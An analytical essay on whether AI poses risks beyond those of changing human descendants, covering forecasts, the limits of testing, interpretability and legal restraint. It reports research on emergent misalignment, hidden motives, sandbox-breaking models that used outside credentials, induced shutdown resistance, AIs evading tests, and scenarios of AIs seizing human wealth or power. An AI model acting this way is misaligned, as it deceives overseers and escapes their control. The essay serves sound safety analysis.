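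Suppose a 1% change means that each generation keeps 99% of what its parents cared about. After a hundred generations, or about 2,500 years, 37% of the original would remain. Someone who cares only about where values end up should not mind whether this takes 2,500 years or ten, and Hanson says he has met people who take that view. Aaronson also cares about how values get there. When change is slow, parents in each generation choose what to teach and children decide what to keep. A generation that regrets a change can undo it, much as values reversed direction in six of the forty countries that Daryani and colleagues traced. Slow change may therefore lead to better values, as well as being more pleasant to live through.

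Aaronson makes a related point about identity. He has little in common with himself at two, but he still identifies with that child because he can identify with himself at thirty, who could identify with himself at twenty, and so on back. Hanson replied that AI would change continuously too, with each version not very different from the one before. Aaronson thinks self-improvement worries people because it seems to break that continuity.

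Even when each step is small, people need time between steps to influence their successors. Suppose a company releases a new AI every month, and each version keeps 99% of the values of the last. After a hundred versions, 37% would remain, as before, but only a little over eight years would have passed. Somebody could trace an unbroken line from the first version to the last, but a child born at the start would still be in primary school at the end, and most adults would have had no say in the changes.

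If human culture changed as fast as AI might, most people would have no say in that change either. But every human begins as a child who depends on adults for years, so older people always have some early influence over the next generation. The developers of an AI have more control over it than any parent has over a child, but they are a few thousand people at a handful of companies. If AI systems come to design their own successors, even the developers will have less influence.

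Hanson also thinks people unfairly compare today's humans with the strangest AIs of the distant future. He says the first powerful AIs will be much like us, and that foom frightens people because it would bring the strange ones sooner. This supports his case only if the strange ones are otherwise far off. Aaronson expects that even a superintelligent AI that appeared suddenly would arrive in a world already full of humans and AIs working closely together. They agree that the near future looks reasonable if AIs stay in a tight feedback loop with the people who build and use them. Aaronson says even a few per cent chance of foom would justify spending resources on it, and Hanson agrees.

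### What divided the forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much of the disagreement about AI is about timing. The study brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were specialists in the field, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried participants a median of 31.

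The worried participants and the sceptics hardly persuaded each other. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about severe harm from AI over the next 1,000 years, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. The gap was about 20 percentage points on the first question and 10 on the second. The worried group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics' on the first question, but only about 1.3 times theirs on the second.

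Timing seems to explain much of the disagreement. The worried group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the millennium. The worried group gave a median date of 2045 for when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens, and the sceptics gave 2450. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group tended to start from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones.

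But Rosenberg and colleagues changed the outcome as well as the period between the two questions. Severe harm included extinction, but also a halving of the human population or very low average well-being. A rough calculation shows that the longer period can't explain the whole difference between the sceptics' answers. If their 30% were spread evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, about nineteen times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe. They must also have expected most of the harm to come late, or to fall short of extinction and permanent collapse. Rosenberg and colleagues also found disagreement about how often AIs would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

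The most useful result for Hanson's argument is that many people who are calm about this century are not calm about AI in the long run. Hanania reacts similarly in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. He reports that Hanson expects artificial life to conquer the earth eventually and be quite unlike us, but he still finds Hanson much more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because Hanson doesn't guarantee that any of it will happen in our lifetimes. If people are calm because they expect this to happen later, evidence that it will happen sooner should worry them. But the study can't show whether they would be equally worried about humans, because nobody asked the two groups what might go wrong in a thousand years without AI.

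When AI arrives is also a separate question from how fast it gains power. It could arrive late and take over in a week, or arrive soon and gain influence over a century. A late arrival gives people time to prepare. If their preparations turn out to be wrong, it matters more that AI gains power slowly enough for them to react.

### Capability and power in 2026

The sceptics in that study gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100, but they expected it to take another 350 years for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. They evidently saw capability and power as very different, and the two have to be kept separate when assessing evidence about the present pace.

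AI capability is rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%.

The pace of AI progress has surprised even people who study it professionally. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI took over AI research during 2027. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that the group then moved its forecasts to the early 2030s for fully autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, expected an automated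 coder in mid-2028. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, even if it could have the best humans in the world instead. They also put the chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

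Forecasts that change this much within a year may change again. But Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the report did not just confirm their existing beliefs. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding.

Power is arriving more slowly than capabilities are improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will do more to set the pace of its effects. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system still has to retrain its doctors, satisfy its insurers and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Kapoor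 and his colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. According to Infobae, METR warns that its own index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers a takeover directly from a benchmark score, but it has weaknesses. Slow institutions delay the correction of mistakes as well as the adoption of AI, so they protect people only while AI needs permission to act. The Indian Express mentions several prominent hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous AI agents, and hackers can act without waiting for institutions to adopt AI. The companies that build AI also adopt it fastest, and delays elsewhere do the least to slow their work on the next model. AI might also gain influence gradually, as people hand over one task after another,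 and slow institutions would prolong that process without necessarily stopping it.

Hanson's claim that fast human change would be just as bad applies only if humans do change fast. So far, only AI is visibly speeding up. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made about two years' progress in one year, while surveys show most human values moving slowly over decades. Unless that changes, speed distinguishes AI systems from future humans, and it makes several dangers worse even if the values on both sides stay the same.

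### Slowing down

If speed is part of the danger, one response is to reduce it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all leading AI companies to slow down voluntarily. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and US President Donald Trump disagreed with it. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect that if a company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself.

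On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Unlike the delay, which moves one date, this wait slows the feedback in which each model helps develop the next, because it lengthens the time between models.

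The effect of a six-week delay, like the value of a lead, depends on the pace of progress. If capability doubles every year, a company that waits six weeks falls behind rivals who don't wait by a factor of about 1.08. If it doubles every month, the factor is about 2.6. So a company that delays falls further behind when progress is fast, which is also when society most needs the delay. That is a reason for companies to slow down together. A single company's delay may also do little for everyone else. In December the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

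When Grace asked Hanson about waiting to gain more control over future values, he thought it unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He imagined people in 1960 spending twenty years thinking about computers before building any more. He said they probably wouldn't have come up with much, because people learn about many things only by doing them. This is a good argument against stopping all work on AI and waiting for insight. It applies less to a company that postpones its next model while it studies the ones it already has, since it can still learn a lot by experimenting on those.

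## Does poor understanding of the entities add a separate concern?

Studying today's models before building the next ones helps only if the study produces understanding, and AI developers admit that they have little. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, by the blogger velocityeleven, quotes Amodei, who wrote in April 2025 that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The powerful black boxes argument starts from the same admission. Someone who shares Hanson's view could reply that nobody understands people either, but whether that reply works depends on what "understand" means.

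### Mechanism, behaviour and aims

We can understand something by knowing how it works inside, by predicting what it will do, or by knowing what it is trying to achieve. One kind of understanding doesn't guarantee the others. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, so they could predict its effects without knowing the mechanism. A beginner playing chess against a strong program knows that it is trying to win and can predict that it will, but can't predict its moves. A commuter may know that the woman opposite always gets off at the fourth stop without knowing why.

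We mostly don't understand the mechanisms behind people's behaviour. No neuroscientist can examine a nurse's brain and tell why she chose nursing or whether she will steal from her patients. Engineers can look at every number inside an AI system, but they can't explain what most of them do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. If not understanding the mechanism were enough to justify fear, we should fear our neighbours too.

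The same is true of brain emulations. Engineers could perhaps build one by copying a brain cell by cell, without learning how it thinks, and the original person's family would still know roughly how it would react to bad news. So if poor understanding separates AI systems from human descendants, the difference must be in how well we can tell what they will do and what they want.

### How people predict people

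We predict other people largely by using ourselves as a model. To guess whether a new neighbour will misuse the spare key you gave her, you imagine holding someone else's key, then adjust for what you know about her. This works without a theory of the brain because your brain is much like hers. It fails with people who are unlike you in relevant ways, such as a psychopath or someone whose religion gives an ordinary act a meaning you have never heard of.

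We also have thousands of years of records, from very different societies, of what people did when they were starving, rich, besieged, in love or in command of an army. These records contain too much cruelty to show that people are safe, but they do show roughly which situations lead people to do harm. That helps us take precautions, such as auditing a club treasurer's accounts.

Both methods work to some extent for AI systems. Language models have learned from human writing, so what a person would say is often a good guide to what a model will say, but nobody knows where the resemblance ends. The record is also short, because capable AI agents have existed for only a few years and most versions have been in use for only months, and it includes no case of an AI governing a country.

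### What 10,000 clean trials prove

Developers try to make up for the short record by testing. Suppose an AI system never misbehaves in 10,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. At any higher rate, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of failure-free trials.

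Engineers can put an AI through the same dilemma 10,000 times, restarting it from exactly the same state each time. A person would remember the earlier attempts, so no employer knows nearly as much about a job applicant. Still, even if the AI never misbehaved in those trials, the result would be consistent with it misbehaving 300 times a day while handling a million requests daily. To lower the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without misbehavior.

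A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the trials resemble the situations in which people will later use the AI. More trials of the same kind can't solve this. If the system did bookkeeping in all 10,000 trials, the testers have learned how often it fails at bookkeeping but have no upper limit on how often it would fail at running a bank, where it could do things that no bookkeeper can. They could simulate a bank, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a simulation weaker evidence.

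An AI is hardest to test in the most dangerous role, because the only way to learn for certain what it would do if it could overpower everyone else is to give it that power. A person who has never held high office is also untested, but voters can at least look at how other people behaved in office.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Even people who know exactly what they have taught a model can be badly wrong about what it will do. In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

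*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that Betley and colleagues' comparison models did not go wrong in this way when trained on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. So insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. One explanation is that a model treats its training examples as evidence about who wrote them, and changes its behaviour everywhere to match the author it has inferred. Someone who quietly gives a customer unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too, unlike a teacher of computer security.

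*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation with an experiment. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity that existed before the harmful training began and was shared across training on four unrelated subjects. When they suppressed the pattern throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model that had received no harmful training, up to 45.4% of the model's answers were misaligned.

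Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen sets of examples and gave them 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment sometimes misbehaved in very different ways, so knowing that a model is misaligned is not enough to predict how it will misbehave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), however, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could partly predict how well a model would answer particular questions after narrow training from its internal activity before that training.

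These experiments give mixed support to the idea that AI minds are alien. A model that behaves like a malicious character is following a pattern it could have learned from human stories, and we can make sense of its behaviour afterwards. But a programmer who spent a month writing careless code would not come to favour human extinction, so a trainer who expected the model to react as a person would have made the wrong prediction.

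Insecure code looks suspicious, but training data that looks ordinary can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated ways. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 sets of training examples that do this. One set consisted of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

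Ye and colleagues then showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 of these sets and asked them to predict which of eight behaviours each set would produce. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guesses would have been right in 50%, because many sets produced several of the behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was right in 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets made more common.

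The search favoured sets whose effects were hard to predict, and many of the effects were modest, so experts probably predict the effects of ordinary training data better. But such accidents also happen in commercial products. Ye and colleagues mention a set of examples about business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. These examples made the model less honest, and nobody discovered this until after the company had released it.

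Developers would like to catch such effects before training. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), screening for suspicious words or meanings detected no risk. A new method did better, but it predicted that one hidden behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time, when the actual figure was 63.4%.

### Looking inside

If the training data and tests don't reveal enough about a model's aims, researchers can look for them in its internal activity. A language model converts the words it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words of its own. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate these lists into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of a list, and another copy tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, because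 a description that lets the second copy recover the numbers has probably captured what they represent. When they tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet, the descriptions indicated that it had planned to end with "rabbit" before it reached that word.

They also tried the method on a harder problem. They had given a Claude model a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor had to work out the motive without seeing the data used to instill it. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

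This is a big improvement, but an audit that misses a hidden motive at least 85% of the time can't show that a model has none. Suppose one model in ten had a dangerous hidden motive, and audits never raised a false alarm. If audits caught 15% of the dangerous models, 8.6% of the models that passed would be dangerous, compared with 1.1% if audits caught 90%.

The descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes including details that were not in the text the model read. Anyone can catch these errors by checking the text, but a false account of the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. The method also takes too much computation to apply to everything a model does. Barez and colleagues list incomplete explanations and difficulty with larger models among the field's open problems, and they warn that partial understanding can make people too confident.

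Still, no psychologist has this kind of access to a person. Nobody can stop an applicant mid-sentence, read what she was about to say, and repeat the interview with an identical copy of her.

### From one version to the next

A person's past behaviour is useful evidence partly because people change slowly, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that the company had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks required breaking out of the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used login details or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

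This is a change for the better. If Anthropic's engineers made it on purpose, it shows that they can correct a fault once they find it. But Mythos 5.2 came out only about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, and a customer who expected the newer model to behave like the older one would have overestimated this behaviour nearly sevenfold. The next change might be for the worse. A model can also change without a new release. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of workshop papers, describes models that passed every safety test and then became severely misaligned after a single harmless training step.

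Anthropic relies partly on continuity between versions when it argues that its models are safe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. It also acknowledges, as a limitation, that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic presents its safety argument for each model as a set of changes from the previous one. He fears that old arguments will stay in use after they stop being credible, because each change looks too small to matter. For now, he mostly agrees with the company's conclusion.

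Better test results also don't necessarily lead to lower risk estimates. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 records that the company had rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, as "very low". In November the company rated the risk from Mythos 5.2 slightly higher, as "low", even though the newer model did far better in the sandbox. A more capable model can do more damage with the same faults, so developers have to understand it better to keep the risk from rising.

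### Strange motives in new situations

In their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to produce good behaviour during training. Those drives could produce quite different behaviour once the AI has new options. Similarly, evolution gave humans a sex drive that reliably led to children until condoms let people have sex without conceiving.

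Carlsmith responds to Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay from November 2025, shortly before he took a job at Anthropic. He finds it plausible that AI motives will be strange, but he is less certain of this than they are, because models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. He agrees that the less human-like a motive is, the harder it is to predict how it will apply in a new case. For example, if we knew that a program recognised cats exactly as people do, we could expect it to get a new picture right wherever a person would. Without knowing how it recognises them, we can only judge it by its past results.

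But Carlsmith denies that strange motives must lead to disaster. Image classifiers evidently don't see as we do, since they can misread pictures that would fool no human, but they are reliable enough for many uses, even on pictures unlike those they learned from. He imagines an AI that values "schmonesty" instead of honesty. Schmonesty produces honest behaviour throughout training and differs from honesty only in certain other cases. The AI is safe as long as those cases don't include the ones that matter. Similarly, we don't conclude that one of two honest people will cheat us because they may disagree about bizarre hypothetical situations.

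But the difference could appear in a new role. Suppose schmonesty forbids lying to people but not to other software. Nobody will notice while the AI talks mainly to people. If it then takes over a company's purchasing and negotiates all day with other AIs, it may lie constantly.

Carlsmith also thinks that how accurate an AI's values must be depends on how the AI uses them. Recognising a cat in an unfamiliar photograph is easier than making the most catlike image possible. The argument that value is fragile concerns AIs that search for extremes, but Carlsmith would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. To refuse, an AI only has to recognise a forbidden action, which is more like recognising a cat. He therefore suspects that small errors in an AI's motives are less likely to undermine such a refusal than an attempt to perfect the universe.

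Carlsmith still sees a difficult step between situations where an AI has no real chance of seizing power and situations where it does. Developers can study the AI in the first kind of situation, but its good behaviour has to carry over to the second, where it has more power and therefore greater temptation and more ways to act. There may also be other differences that nobody has thought of. He suggests making the step smaller by increasing an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, testing it thoroughly at its new level, and then continuing to check a random sample of its work. These checks would have caught the lying purchasing agent, provided they covered its messages to other AIs.

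Carlsmith complains that worried people often count an AI's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is dangerous, but don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is safe. He is right that both are evidence. But when a single failure could be catastrophic, it takes an extremely large number of good cases to provide much reassurance, as the rule of three shows. He accepts that AIs that might destroy the world need to meet a far higher standard than image classifiers, and he calls the prospect of relying on powerful AIs with poorly understood motives extremely scary.

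### Cattle, engines and great-grandchildren

People can use living things safely without knowing how they work. Farmers bred cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and bakers used yeast without knowing that it was alive. But a dangerous bull could harm only the few people near it, and farmers had hundreds of generations to learn which animals to breed from. Powerful AI could harm a whole country, and its abilities may grow too quickly for people to learn about it so gradually.

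*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a post by an AI researcher, makes a similar comparison with engines. Engineers don't need to know how each atom of gas behaves because a higher-level understanding is enough, and the researcher expects the same to be true of AI. Higher-level understanding works for gases because they contain so many molecules that individual differences average out, and the resulting laws hold in every engine. Nobody has found similar laws for predicting what a language model will do when given a new job.

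Hanson is probably right that ignorance makes people more afraid of AI, but that doesn't make their fear unreasonable. It is sensible, for example, to refuse to eat an unfamiliar mushroom. If ignorance were the main source of the fear, we would expect people who know a lot about AI to be less afraid. But in the forecasting study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the worried participants were the specialists. This is weak evidence, since people who already fear AI are more likely to specialise in its risks.

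Hanson has better grounds for saying that we also know very little about future humans. We can't test or interview anyone born in 2300, and we don't know what they will care about. In these respects we already know more about Claude.

We know little about someone born in 2300 because they are so far from us in time. The people who will most need to predict that person are their parents, teachers and rivals, who will know them well, so our ignorance will be gone by the time it could do any harm. But the people who build and work beside today's AI systems don't understand them.

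This answer would be weaker if culture changed very fast, because old people might find the young baffling. But people a few years older than the young would understand them better and could explain them to everyone else. The old would also still know that the young get tired, feel pain and usually love whoever raised them. Descendants who had redesigned their own minds might not share even these traits. We would then lose our usual way of predicting them, and Hanson's comparison with AI would be much closer.

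### Ignorance as a multiplier

To test whether ignorance is dangerous in itself, suppose two countries use identical AI systems to run identical power grids. Engineers in one country understand their system perfectly, and those in the other don't understand theirs at all. Both systems have a flaw that will make them cut off hospitals first in a rare kind of storm.

If nobody intervenes, both systems will do the same damage. But the engineers who know about the flaw can repair it, or put a person in charge during storms, while the others will discover it when the hospitals lose power, too late to prevent the damage.

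Poor understanding therefore multiplies the other dangers, so it adds more risk when they are larger. A baker who doesn't understand yeast risks only a spoiled loaf. Poor understanding of an AI is much more serious, especially when the AI gains power quickly and nobody can overrule it.

If people don't know what an AI will do, it could also be safer than they think, and they would then miss the benefits of trusting it. They could correct that mistake later, but if they trusted it too much, they might not get the chance.

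For now, poor understanding distinguishes AI systems from future humans, because we have neither a shared nature nor a long record from which to predict how an AI will behave in a new and more powerful role. That could change if engineers learn to read an AI's aims reliably. They would then know more about it than any parent knows about a child, and poor understanding would no longer be a reason to fear AI more than our descendants.

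## Would the restraints on powerful humans also restrain AIs?

We can't reliably read our neighbours' aims either, but we rarely need to, because police, courts, employers and other neighbours give even a selfish person good reasons to behave. Hanson expects the same arrangements to work on AIs. If he is right, AIs' strange values and our poor understanding of them are much less dangerous than they seem.

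### Law before values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. They would look for a place where people wanted their skills, goods were cheap and nobody would rob or kill them. Few would choose by the inhabitants' answers to the World Values Survey. Hanson thinks we should choose future robots in the same way. While they are about as capable as we are, we should want able, law-abiding robots to trade with. Once they far surpass us, we will have few skills to sell, so, like people choosing a country to retire to, we will mostly need the robots to respect our property. If they do, even a small share of a vastly richer world could pay for a comfortable life.

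He adds the important condition that the robots use the same law with us as they use among themselves. If AIs need property law to trade with one another, they endanger a law they rely on when they break it against humans. If a separate law covered humans, AIs could drop it without losing anything themselves.

In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to a paper by Chalmers, Hanson argues that people worry too much about values. Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew, so it made sense for them to fear strangers. Contracts, treaties and courts now let us trade with foreigners whose customs we dislike. These work if each side understands the other's language, knows roughly what to expect, and can check whether the other keeps its promises. Shared values can even cause conflict, as when two groups bid against each other for houses by the sea.

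Nobody can yet predict well how AIs will behave in new roles, so it is harder to know what to expect from them than from humans. Hanson is also mostly thinking of shared tastes, not concern for others. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI’s values are?* argues that an AI that wanted *you* to enjoy yourself would do far more for you than one that merely traded with you. Hanson's case for law is therefore most persuasive if nobody knows how to make an AI care about us.

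### Why nobody robs the retired

Hanson points out in his 2023 essay on reasonable AI fears that working adults could kill all the retirees and take their property. He says economists attribute their restraint mostly to the threat of legal punishment and social disapproval, though some people attribute it to altruism and worry that AIs will lack it. The robbers would also have to fear the precedent, because a first seizure of property is hard to organise but makes a second one easier, and some of the first robbers might be victims of the second. *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, an earlier post, quotes his 1994 essay on uploads (an older word for ems). He wrote there that if short people killed all the tall people tonight, the blond people might be next.

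He expects competition to help too. If many organisations supply AIs of similar ability, a firm whose AI cheats people will lose customers and have to pay damages. The worst failures he foresees in such a world are like military coups, or like managers stealing from a firm's owners. These are bad for the people involved but usually don't threaten everyone else.

A simple calculation shows how strongly the fear of setting a precedent could deter AIs from seizing human wealth. Suppose humans own 20% of all wealth, and many equally rich AIs own the rest. If the AIs seize the humans' share and divide it equally, each becomes 25% richer. But suppose the seizure also gives each AI some chance of losing everything in later fighting that enriches nobody. If that chance is 20%, each AI's expected wealth is unchanged, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. The break-even risk always equals the humans' share of wealth,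 so if humans owned only 1%, an added risk of just over 1% would deter the AIs. Being poor would therefore give humans some protection, as long as the AIs thought their own wealth might be seized next.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks which of the forces that sustain law would also restrain agents without sympathy. Secretly recruiting a majority for a crime is hard whether the recruits are humans or AIs, and any agent can fear becoming a victim in a later round of theft. Compassion and conformity also help to stabilise human societies, but AIs may not have them to the same degree. The fact that workers don't rob retirees is therefore weak evidence for Hanson's view that law would restrain AIs, since most people wouldn't rob the old even if they could do it safely. Workers also have a selfish reason to protect retirees, because they expect to be old one day, but AIs don't expect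 to become human.

A better test is how majorities treat people they dislike, such as criminals and hated minorities. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* tentatively concludes that majorities sometimes treat them terribly, but usually much better than they would without law. A commenter on the post objects that genocides have been common over the past two centuries.

Fear of being the next victim also depends on the lack of an obvious stopping point. There is no sharp line between tall and short people, so nobody can be sure of being outside the next group of victims. "Take everything from the humans, then stop" is a much clearer rule. If every AI expected the others to follow it, the added risk of becoming the next victim would be close to zero, and AIs would gain from robbing humans even if humans owned very little.

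Hanson is aware of this. He notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and he wants AIs to live and work among us, using the same institutions for loans and sales. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* suggests that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would further blur the line between humans and AIs. People would have to build the protection Hanson describes, and at present the line is very sharp, since AI systems can't own property or sue anyone.

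### Refusal and blame

In the conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson asked Aaronson what keeps large corporations and government agencies in line. Hanson thought competition and law did, since nobody supposes that a corporation shares our values. Aaronson said it was crucial that these organisations are made up of humans. A corporation has a chief executive and a board, and we can blame them as individuals when it does something terrible.

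Hanson doubted that the people inside a firm do much to restrain it. He thought a firm that could profit from doing wrong and get away with it would usually find employees willing to do it. He said executives behave because the law can hold them accountable, and an AI in the same job would behave for the same reason. Aaronson asked how the law would hold an AI accountable. Hanson said that we know many ways and just haven't chosen among them, but Aaronson was sceptical.

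Punishment only works on something that has something to lose. Prison takes years from a person's life, but a program can wait out a sentence, and deleting one copy may be little punishment if other copies keep running. A court would also have to identify which AI was responsible. *How to Count AIs (2026)* addresses this problem of identification and liability by proposing legal entities for AI agents, which it calls A-corps. An entity with its own money can at least pay a fine. Hanson may therefore be right that accountability doesn't require a human, but someone still has to design a system that holds AIs accountable.

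People can also refuse to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments rely on police and soldiers, who may ignore an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Hanson's remark about willing employees is convincing for ordinary fraud, which needs only a few people, but a massacre or a coup may need thousands, many of whom have relatives among the victims.

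*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* credits human control with preventing nuclear war. In a famous case from 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false. The paper asks whether military AI could allow the same kind of disobedience. Engineers could perhaps train an AI to refuse unlawful orders, and every copy would then refuse them. But a government planning a coup would be unlikely to ask for that feature. The paper suggests that each country might insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their weapons.

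### When AIs hold most of the power

Carlsmith thinks Hanson assumes too much about what happens once AIs have most of the "hard power", meaning the ability to win by force. Police can arrest a strong man because together they are stronger than he is. If AIs are stronger than all human police and armies combined, humans can't enforce anything against them, and the threat of punishment has to come from other AIs.

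*Might law save us from uncaring AI* partly answers Hanson. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. The victims' weakness doesn't matter as long as enough strong members keep the commitment. The number of strong members matters more. If three agents together have as much power as everyone else combined, they can organise a takeover far more easily than millions could.

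AIs might also have less use for law than we do. The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture abstract, argues that law is valuable because people have limited memories, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value it. AIs would still come into conflict with one another, but they might settle disputes by a faster method that humans couldn't take part in. The AIs could then live in peace without the shared law that Hanson relies on.

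Aaronson raised a similar doubt with an example from history. A Jewish family considering a return to Europe in the 1930s might have found a country with acceptable laws, but would have been foolish to ignore its culture, because law and culture change together. He told Hanson that if powerful beings have values fundamentally alien to yours, no law may be able to protect you. Lantz has him say that this might be the clearest disagreement the two had found.

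Today's law may even encourage conflict. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. For illustration, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1. If only one side attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking therefore gets a side 5 instead of 3 if the other stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks. So both sides attack and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each would get from peace.

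According to a shorter version of the argument published by LawAI, threatening AIs with legal punishment doesn't help, because an AI in this position already expects humans to act against it. Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and go to court, as corporations can. An AI with possessions and future income would have something to lose from a war. Hanson also advises against keeping AIs as slaves, since they might revolt. He expects AIs to multiply until their wages barely cover their running costs, so their owners would give up little by freeing them.

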